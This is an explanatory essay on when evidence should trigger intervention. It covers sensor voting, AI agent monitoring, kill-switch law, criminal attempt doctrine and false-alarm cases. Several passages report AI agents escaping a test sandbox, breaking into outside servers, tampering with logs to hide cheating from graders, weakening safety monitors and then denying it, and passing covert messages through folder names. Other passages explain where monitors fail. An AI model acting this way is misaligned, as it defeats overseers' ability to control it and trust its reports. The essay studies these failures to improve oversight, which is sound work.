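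An older engineering remedy for faulty sensors is to install several and combine their readings by vote. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the trigger acts when at least two of three sensors detect the event. The table assumes that each sensor independently gives a false alarm in 1 percent of quiet periods and misses 1 percent of real events. It also shows how many sensors an enemy would have to fool.

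| Rule | False trips | Missed events | Sensors to fool for a false trip | Sensors to fool to hide an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two | 2% | 0.01% | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Two out of three | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |
| Two out of four | 0.06% | 0.0004% | 2 | 3 |

With two sensors, designers can reduce one kind of error only by roughly doubling the other. Requiring two out of three sensors to trip makes both errors about 33 times rarer than with one sensor. Adding a fourth sensor, while still requiring only two to trip, doubles the false trips but makes missed events about 75 times rarer than with three. It also lets technicians test one sensor while the other three run as a two-out-of-three system. This suits a nuclear reactor's shutdown system, because a needless shutdown costs money but a missed emergency may be catastrophic.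 For an irreversible action, requiring three out of four may be better. This swaps the two error rates, giving 0.0004 percent false trips and 0.06 percent missed events.

These figures don't hold in a common-cause failure, where one condition disables several sensors at once, however many identical sensors there are. In November 2014, ice jammed two of the three identical angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 at almost the same angle as it climbed out of Bilbao. The flight computers used the two that agreed, rejected the third, which was working, and later pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control, and it landed safely.

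The rejected reading in such a case may be the only sign of trouble. Roger and colleagues got useful information from disagreement between measurements, which a voting system loses if it discards the minority reading. Designers can keep the vote but also send the disagreement to a human, or have it block an irreversible action until someone has checked.

### Different sensors in different places

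Aircraft designers can combine methods that rely on different physical principles, as missile warning systems do with heat and radar. The aircraft's computers can estimate the angle of attack from its speed, weight and movement, and compare the estimate with the vane readings. Ice that jams a vane does not change the weight used in the estimate. If the two methods share a power supply, a computer or a data link, the protection is only partial, because one fault there can corrupt both.

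A sensor's location also matters. SmartVault can reach a camera inside the vault, but it may not be able to reach a guard outside with a separate camera. For an AI agent that works with files, the equivalent of that guard is a log on another computer that the agent can add to but not edit. ARC suggests using many redundant sensors and having people try to defeat them before anyone relies on them. If the sensors are well protected, random actions would hardly ever produce a convincing fake, so a system would have to search for a way to make one. That search might be easier to detect than the fake.

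This protection works only while the monitored system has limited power. If a "reading" is whatever ends up in a database, a system that gained control of the database could erase every trace. ARC also considers it dangerous to rely on defenders staying stronger than capable AI systems that would tamper if they could.

The most direct remedy is to check the object itself. The owner can open the vault and test the diamond. An operator who fears that an agent has deleted a backup can try to restore a file from it. Such checks are often too slow to confirm an emergency before the decision deadline, but they can show beforehand whether the sensors are reliable. If an inspector opens the vault on a random 5 percent of days, a fake that has to last 60 days has about a 5 percent chance of escaping every inspection (0.95⁶⁰). The system must not be able to predict the inspections, or it could put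 everything in order just before each one.

### Is intent or a physical effect cheaper to fake?

A government can bluff with a speech, and it can conceal a plan by telling only a few people. Military preparations are harder to stage, but an army can pass off real ones as an exercise, as Russia did before invading Ukraine. How hard it is to fake a physical effect depends mostly on its scale. A person can turn an angle-of-attack vane with a finger, and a cheap speaker can make an accelerometer give false readings. To fake a missile launch that a satellite would detect, an enemy would need a huge flame that moves like a rocket, and the simplest way to produce one is to launch a rocket. The heat, shock and radiation from a nuclear explosion are even harder to fake over a whole region.

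However, an enemy does not have to fake the effect if it can fake the report. Suppose a trigger requires two sensors to agree, and deceiving them costs A and B. If both readings pass through a data link that costs L to break into, the cost of a false alarm is:

cost of deception = the smaller of A + B and L

Adding a third sensor on the same link makes the sensors harder to fool but does not make the link harder to attack. Once the link is the easier target, the money is better spent on protecting it or giving each sensor its own link. In the American nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the false data entered the system after the sensors, with no enemy involved.

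Sensors can cryptographically sign and timestamp their readings, which makes it hard to alter them or replay old ones without detection. A signature proves which device sent a reading and when, but not that the device measured a real event. If sound from a loudspeaker makes an accelerometer report false motion, the sensor will still sign that reading.

Evidence inside a computer is easier to fake than heat or shock. An AI agent with permission to change a file may also be able to change the log that records it, with almost no effort. In the experiment with the coded vault, replacing one function made an empty vault print the word "Diamond". A changed file counts as sensed evidence, but it is hard to fake only if the agent cannot alter the record.

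Even so, a false report of a large physical event is usually easier to expose than a false report of someone's intent. If sensors report that a bomb has destroyed a city, an officer can check by calling people who live there.

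## Should an AI monitor react to an agent's reasoning or to its actions?

An operator who doubts what a software agent has done can usually check only data on a computer. The closest counterpart of sensed physical evidence is a recorded action, such as a delete command in a log, or a system state that someone has checked, such as the list of files still on a disk. The counterpart of predicted intent is the model's *chain of thought* (the text it writes while it works through a task) or its internal activity (the pattern of numbers inside it as it writes).

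Software also provides a kind of evidence that missile warning lacks. Agents act by sending commands to other programs, and a monitor can hold a command and read exactly what it says before it runs. The monitor does not have to guess what the agent will try. It only has to work out what the command would do and whether the user wants that. It must decide before the command runs, but it can often delay the command to allow more time.

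An agent with enough access can alter its logs, so the analogy with physical evidence fails for them. During tests in 2026, OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to erase or change their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automatic grader. OpenAI writes in its technical report on those tests that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. It also writes that the models were explicit about the attempts in their chain of thought, so their reasoning revealed the tampering even though reasoning is supposedly weaker evidence than logs.

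An operator cannot count on an agent's reasoning to reveal its intent. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, in which a model's chain of thought did not always match its real motivations or goals. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that some agents weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitors while carrying out tasks, and that one then denied it.

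### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, in an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere instead of solving the tasks as intended. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of them, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

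| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other notes on an internal software server and reached the internet without permission | One team noticed, but the leaders of incident response did not know about the notes in early July |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
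| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server, after taking administrator control of it | Took the server offline, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Found another flaw, reached the internet and ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers | Had not yet detected the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Followed up a new alert, stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

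A real event triggered the 27 June alert, and the staff correctly identified its source. They let the run continue anyway, perhaps because network scanning looks normal in a hacking test. They had good evidence of what the agents had done but underestimated what the agents would do next. A recorded action is of little use as a trigger unless someone has decided in advance which actions require a stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

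### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI changed its monitoring after the breach. The new arrangement uses internal activity, reasoning and actions together. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's commands, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

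A single detector would have to be extremely accurate to do this alone. As an invented example, if it wrongly flagged one token in a million and a training run produced a billion tokens a day, it would raise 1,000 false alarms a day. The risk of so many false alarms is why the resource-intensive investigators come second.

Under the rule, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitor flags concerning activity. If the alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. An agent might therefore keep working for about an hour after the first detection, and it could delete a great deal in that time.

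An officer should not launch without confirming a missile attack, but an OpenAI engineer should pause unless they can disprove an alert. Both rules favour the action people can reverse. OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if the staff it pages do not respond. Although this would be a dead-man switch, a needless stop would do little harm because staff can run the test again.

The monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers, although the share varies widely. OpenAI requires it whenever a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools during tests or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

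OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident and improving its searches for that kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how the monitor would handle a new kind of attack. The June alert came two weeks before the breach, so a rule that makes people act on alerts may help more than a better detector.

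Even so, the rule might not have stopped the run in June. An engineer could interpret it to mean that an alert about a network scan is false because scanning was part of the test. OpenAI could close this gap by listing actions that require a pause even when staff think they know the reason for them.

### Anthropic's auto mode

Claude Code is an Anthropic program in which the AI model Claude writes and runs software. It used to ask the user to approve most commands, and users accepted 93 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, judges each command before it runs and decides whether to allow it. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its subscription plans in August 2026.

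Actions that only read data go ahead without a check. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse them with version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. Most other actions go to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and errs on the side of blocking. The second reasons at length about the actions the first stage flags.

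| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed, real cases | Dangerous actions missed, invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real cases were 52 actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. The monitor misses more dangerous actions with the second stage than without it, but it wrongly blocks only about one action in 250 instead of one in 12. After a wrong block, Claude only has to retry, since it learns the reason and looks for another way. The program stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

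The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic wants it to judge "what the agent did, not what the agent said". An agent might argue that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and a web page it had read might contain instructions planted by an attacker. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and tool output made the classifier worse at catching real cases of dangerous actions. A version that read only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

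Auto mode therefore still has to infer intent, but the user's rather than the agent's. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. This fits Bhatia and Neuman's view that software can check rules but can only estimate what a user wants.

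For some commands, the classifier also receives information about the system. The command "git reset --hard" discards any changes that the user has not yet saved to the project's history, which could be a week's work or nothing at all. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier now receives the project's current status before such a command runs. It also receives information about whether an upload's destination is public or private. These checks come closest to physical confirmation because they measure what the command would affect.

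Some evidence suggests that a monitor catches more attacks when it has more information about its surroundings. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. Anthropic then improved the monitoring classifier, mainly by giving it more of this information, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the improved version caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught.

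### What a human click confirms

Anthropic also compared the classifier with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, which ran the sessions in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary approval request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran.

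The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier caught 937 (89 percent). The testers also became less careful over time, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

The study probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But the gap is very large, and real users behave similarly, approving 97 percent of such requests. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes, though, so people do seem to exercise judgement when the question is worth their attention.

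Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve each command would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent, because people blocked just six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people too.

Clicking "approve" doesn't count as physical confirmation, because the reviewer usually looks only at the same command the classifier reads. Reviewers add new evidence when they check further, for example by opening the folder or restoring a file from the backup before approving a deletion. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The study doesn't contradict this, because it measured routine approval rather than careful inspection.

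Anthropic's figures from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Which evidence should count?

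| | OpenAI's arrangement | Anthropic's auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Internal activity, reasoning and actions | User's messages, proposed commands and some system states |
| Timing | Up to about an hour after detection | Before the command runs |
| Response | Staff pause a training run or test | Software blocks one command |
| Cost of a false alarm | Lost research time | Usually one retry |
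| Main weakness | Fast damage, or reasoning that conceals the aim | A series of commands that each look harmless |

Anthropic regards monitoring reasoning and monitoring actions as complementary. A model that hides its reasoning may still propose a command that breaks a rule, while reasoning may reveal the purpose behind commands that look innocent. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents passed messages to each other in folder names. Creating a folder is an ordinary action, so a monitor checking only that command would have had little basis for flagging it.

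The incident does not show which kind of monitor works better. OpenAI later ran its own action checker on a sample of the agents' records and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. The company says either method would probably have given a warning, but neither was monitoring those tests.

Running one monitor many times is a poor substitute for using two kinds of monitor. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic's monitor examined 40 simulated attacks ten times each. It caught eight every time and never caught 20. These figures imply that it caught at least 23 percent of the attacks in an average round. If it had an independent 23 percent chance of catching each attack in each round, only about three attacks would have escaped all ten rounds. Since 20 did, the monitor must have kept missing the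 same attacks, presumably for the same reasons.

Suspicious reasoning should be enough to justify a closer look or a short pause. When deciding whether to block a single command, the monitor should rely mainly on what the command would do, because a deletion is just as permanent when the agent's explanation is innocent. Before an operator permanently deletes anything, someone should check the system's state through a channel the agent cannot alter.

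### Pausing costs less than deleting, but not always little

The threshold formula shows why a pause can rest on weaker evidence than a more drastic response. In an invented example, a break-in by an agent would cost $50 million and a needless pause would cost $200,000. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a break-in is above 0.4 percent. If the operator instead responded by deleting the only copy of a model worth $500 million, the chance would have to be above 91 percent. Even then, deletion would make sense only if a pause could not prevent the same harm.

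A pause also preserves evidence. After the breach, OpenAI stopped the research model that had done most of the damage and moved its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) into restricted storage. OpenAI could still study the model or delete it later.

But stopping can cause delays or harm people. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and in mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, as saying that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Those delays mainly affected the company, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors with two incomplete copies, and a pause in software that controls a power grid could harm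 people who have never used an AI system.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers, which operators can reset quickly, for accidents such as many agents competing for resources faster than people can follow. If an AI system deliberately resists control, he recommends that officials authorise escalating measures step by step, up to shutting down power supplies. He accepts that the most drastic measures would do catastrophic damage, since a long power cut could threaten people on life support.

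To choose between these responses, officials would have to judge whether the system was acting deliberately, which raises the problem of intent again. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework. His case for preparation is easier to apply. Officials will be readier to order a shutdown if hospitals and food suppliers can cope with one. In the formula, preparation lowers C_F, so weaker evidence is enough to justify a shutdown.

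Operators can also pause only part of a system, so that a false alarm affects fewer people. Axios describes a Salesforce product that lets a company stop one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole account.

### Capability tripwires

Some triggers for AI developers apply before there is any suspicious reasoning or action. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes commitments of the form "if a model can do X, protections Y must be in place", with development or release delayed if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users could not easily get this help. Other proposed tripwires include the ability to dramatically accelerate AI research or the discovery of software flaws.

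A developer has to infer such an ability from tests. Karnofsky proposes *limit evals*, the hardest tests that anyone could practically run, such as having the model lead an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that fails much easier tests would very probably fail these too. A model that passes might still lack the ability in the real world. Karnofsky argues that the developer should nonetheless assume a strong possibility that the model has the ability, and act on that assumption, because no practical test remains and only a disaster could provide better evidence.

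Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached this level in hacking. It tightened its controls without waiting for proof. That is reasonable for isolation and extra monitoring, which the company can relax if later tests are reassuring.

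Testing for a tripwire can itself be dangerous. ExploitGym measures the kind of ability such a tripwire covers, and the agents being tested broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was running it with safeguards turned off.

### Chips that need a licence

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a different kind of trigger in 2024. According to Axios's summary, advanced AI chips would work only with a valid operating licence. If the licence had to be renewed regularly, it would act as a dead-man switch, since the chip would stop when no renewal arrived.

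Such a chip works without evidence about what an AI system thinks or does, so a system could not escape the switch by hiding its reasoning. But an expired licence is not evidence of danger, since the operator may only have missed a form. The length of the licence determines which mistakes are more common. With a 30-day licence, a dangerous system could run for up to 30 days after the authorities refused to renew it. A one-hour licence would stop it far sooner, but any fault that cut off renewals for an hour would stop harmless systems too.

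Versions of this technology already exist, but the think tank says developers would have to strengthen them against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate so that all the most advanced chips contained the mechanism.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

H.R. 9917, a bill in the US Congress, would give the federal government power to order a shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes power over a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds like a trigger based on predicted danger.

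U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is narrower because it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill defines four kinds of incident, only one of which requires harm.

| Covered incident | Must it have caused harm? | Does it depend on the system's aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down | No | Partly, since "sabotage" implies a purpose |
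| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | Yes | No |
| Concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No | Yes, if the system concealed an intention |
| Loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | No | Yes |

Under the bill, officials therefore act on incidents, but an incident may be something they can only infer. To find that a system concealed an intention, they would have to establish that it had one, probably from its reasoning or internal activity. A Secretary who wanted to act early could use this definition to treat a prediction as an event that "has occurred".

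Other parts of the bill explicitly cover predicted danger. When writing rules about the shutdown controls that companies must maintain, the Secretary must consider graduated measures for cases with evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident. These range from slowing a system down to shutting it off, and include moving its work to a backup. The Secretary must also consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

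An emergency order must be proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, so even a full shutdown would be reversible for the model, though its users could still suffer permanent losses. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force during that time. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

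It is doubtful that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The government could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, was also involved. Congress could settle the question by excluding only activity inside the test environment.

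In late November 2026 the bill was still before the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

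## When may a system act on a prediction about a person?

The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials act against software. The law sets stricter limits when a prediction concerns a person, who may be arrested or imprisoned as a result. Criminal courts have long had to decide how far someone must go towards a crime before the state may punish them.

### From a plan to an attempt

An intention to commit a crime is not itself a crime. A court cannot punish a man who decides to rob a jeweller and tells nobody, even if his diary proves that he meant it. He may commit a separate offence by voicing the plan, for example by threatening the jeweller or agreeing with a friend to carry out the robbery. To convict him of attempted robbery, a prosecutor must prove both the intention and some conduct towards carrying it out.

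Legal systems differ on how much conduct counts as an attempt. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for US states, requires a "substantial step" in a course of conduct planned to end in the crime. The step must strongly corroborate the criminal purpose. The Code's examples include lying in wait for a victim, scouting the place, and possessing tools that have no lawful use in the circumstances. An older and stricter test, dangerous proximity, depends on how close the person came to completing the crime.

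| What the man does | Is it a substantial step? | Is he dangerously close? |
|---|---|---|
| Decides to rob the shop and writes down a plan | No | No |
| Buys a mask and a hammer | Probably not, since both have lawful uses | No |
| Watches the shop for three evenings and notes when the owner locks up | A jury may find that it is | No |
| Waits round the corner with the mask and a loaded gun | Very probably | Courts disagree |
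| Walks in and points the gun at the owner | Yes | Yes |

In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), New York's highest court applied the stricter test to four men who had driven around looking for a payroll messenger they meant to rob. They had not found him when police arrested them, and the court overturned the conviction because they had never come near him. The English case of *R v Geddes* (1996) is more troubling. A man with no business at a school had been in the boys' toilets, and his bag contained a large knife, rope and tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had only made preparations and had not approached any pupil.

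The Code lets the state step in earlier than the proximity test does because it treats conduct mainly as evidence of intent, while the proximity test treats it as a measure of immediate danger. Both require conduct that a witness could have seen or a camera recorded, and both leave the jury to infer the intention behind it. Legislators have also made some kinds of preparation separate crimes, such as carrying certain weapons or preparing an act of terrorism, so police don't always have to wait for an attempt.

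Under the Code, a person who has taken a substantial step can still avoid conviction by voluntarily and completely giving up the plan. Stopping because a police car has appeared, or postponing the crime, does not qualify.

### Could the state punish someone before the offence?

In *Time and Punishment* (1992), the philosopher Christopher New questioned whether the state must wait for an offence before punishing it. He imagined police who know beyond reasonable doubt that a motorist will speed and who will be unable to catch him afterwards. Courts convict people of past crimes on that standard, which falls short of certainty. If a prediction could meet it too, New argued, a fine before the offence would differ from a fine afterwards only in its timing, which has no moral importance. On this view, people object to early punishment because they doubt the prediction.

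Saul Smilansky replied in *The Time to Punish* (1994) that the motorist is still innocent and can still decide not to speed. Respecting him as a moral agent means leaving him that chance, however confident anyone is that he will speed.

A defender of New could point out that the motorist can still choose not to speed after paying the fine. If he then drives slowly, the state has made a mistake and should refund him, as it should compensate someone it wrongly convicted. But a motorist who has already paid for speeding has less reason to slow down. The state has also treated his decision as settled while he could still change it, which is what Smilansky objects to.

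Smilansky (2007) later argued that his own objection is harder for compatibilists to maintain, since they believe that people can be morally responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. If present conditions already make the offence certain, it is less clear what the state respects by waiting. He took this as a sign of how radical compatibilism is.

New's argument applies only when the punishment leaves the person free to commit the offence, as a fine does for a motorist. If the state imprisons a man for a murder he was going to commit next week, he will not commit it, so there will never be a crime for which he deserved the sentence. The state can defend locking him up only as prevention. Even if Smilansky's objection fails, early punishment is wrong in practice, because no existing method predicts an individual's crimes beyond reasonable doubt.

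### Prevention needs a different justification

Punishment responds to something a person has done, but prevention aims to reduce a risk, so it can begin earlier. In Canada, someone who reasonably fears that another person will injure them can ask a judge for a *peace bond*. The judge can order the other person to keep the peace for up to a year and can add conditions, such as a ban on having weapons. Nobody has to prove that the person committed a crime, but breaking the order is a crime. The person can still decide against violence, and the conditions make violence harder to carry out.

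Preventive measures can be severe. A person detained before trial can lose their job and home even if the court later acquits them. Under the threshold formula, a weak prediction can justify a phone call or an offer of help, but detention needs much stronger grounds and a prompt hearing at which the person can contest them.

### The European ban on predicting crime from a profile

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. The ban applies whatever action follows the prediction, and it also covers selling a system for this purpose or putting one into service. The Act's introductory text lists nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such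 characteristics. It bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which people should be judged on their actual behaviour.

An exception covers AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the activity. For example, a detective who has bank transfers connecting a suspect to a fraud may use software to help analyse them. The exception does not cover starting with a high risk score and then looking for facts to justify it.

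Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which do not bind courts, software that predicts where burglaries will happen is generally outside the ban because it assesses a place. The ban may apply if police then use the result to raise the risk score of a person who lives there. It can also cover a private company that assesses the risk of crime for the police or because a law requires it to, as when a bank screens customers for money laundering. It generally does not cover a company that profiles customers for ordinary business reasons if the risk of crime is only incidental.

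The main weakness is the word "solely", since a developer could add one trivial fact to a profile and claim that the ban no longer applies. Under the guidelines, any additional facts must be real and meaningful, but regulators will have to judge this case by case. Systems that assess the risk of offending on a broader basis are legal, although the Act classes them as high-risk and imposes duties on their makers and users. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties in an amendment known as the digital omnibus, which left Article 5(1)(d) unchanged.

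### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

A rule against profiling cannot prevent every harmful mistake about a person. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was eating crisps outside the school after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that minutes after he put the bag in his pocket, several police officers pulled up, pointed their guns at him and shouted at him to get on the ground. They handcuffed and searched him and found only the bag.

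Baltimore County Public Schools uses software from Omnilert to look for guns in its security camera images. The district published a timeline in its *October 28 2025 staff and community update* (2025).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department employee who works with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
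| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Human reviewers correctly rejected the alert within two minutes. Under the district's procedure, a cancellation ends the matter, but other administrators and staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, for awareness only. According to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*, the principal did not at first know about the cancellation. She passed on the alert 11 minutes after the reviewers had rejected it.

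The reviewers could stop only a response that went through them, and the principal's call reached the police by another route. Omnilert had issued an alert for people to check, but by the time it reached the officers it had become a report of a person with a weapon. A police employee had helped to cancel the alert 17 minutes before the first officer arrived, so someone in the department already had the information the officers needed.

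An Omnilert spokesperson quoted in Campus Safety Magazine blamed the mistake on the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way the student held it. The company called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed (Baltimore Sun, 2025). That fairly describes the software, whose alerts are meant for human review, but it is a poor defence of the whole arrangement, because armed officers were sent to the student after the review had cleared him.

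The software analyses footage from more than 7,000 cameras, so false alarms are inevitable. Even if each camera produced only one in ten years, the district would get about two a day. These false-alarm figures are illustrative, but they show why staff need a reliable way to cancel an alert.

School officials later said that staff needed retraining, The Baltimore Banner reported. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, said that when something goes badly wrong, "you have multiple failure points". Retraining may help the principal, but it leaves the second route open. The district could send unreviewed alerts only to the reviewers. If it wants principals to get alerts before review so they can lock the doors, it could require the precinct to call the reviewers before officers confront anyone. The officers took about six minutes to arrive, so a dispatcher could have called the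 reviewers while they were driving.

Article 5(1)(d) would probably not have applied to this system even in Europe, because the software looked for an object in a picture and did not assess the student's character or background. Its claim was wrong even though it was the kind of evidence the Act favors, a claim about something happening at that moment that anyone could check.

### OpenAI's threshold before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

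OpenAI faced the opposite problem because its staff had to judge a person's words long before any attack. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. According to O'Leary (2026), an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to refer it to the police. The reviewers banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required for a referral.

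The families and other plaintiffs suing OpenAI say that two employees who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat of serious physical harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). No court has yet tested this claim.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. A user may now meet them without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that if the company discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police under the new criteria. She dated the work with experts to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so OpenAI may have changed the criteria before the shooting. If it did, reviewing accounts it had already banned might have led it to refer this one to the police in time.

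OpenAI's current policy, set out in *Our commitment to community safety*, is to notify police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It is unclear what "imminent" now means, since OpenAI says it would refer an account whose owner waited eight months to attack.

### The case for reporting earlier

The old threshold required an attack to be imminent, so it would have excluded this case even if the reviewers had known in June 2025 that the attack would come eight months later. Requiring imminence makes sense for the use of force, as in the law of self-defence between states, because a defender can usually wait until the last moment. But it is a poor condition for a report to the police, who need time to make enquiries.

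Police can also look for evidence that a company can't see. They may be able to find out whether the person has access to guns, whether officers have dealt with the family before, and whether a teacher is worried. These facts would not come from the chatbot, so they could provide independent confirmation. A report to the police would then be an interim step that starts a check without deciding its result.

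A ban alone does little to prevent violence, because it removes the account without dealing with the person. Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered it only after her name became public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

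### The case against

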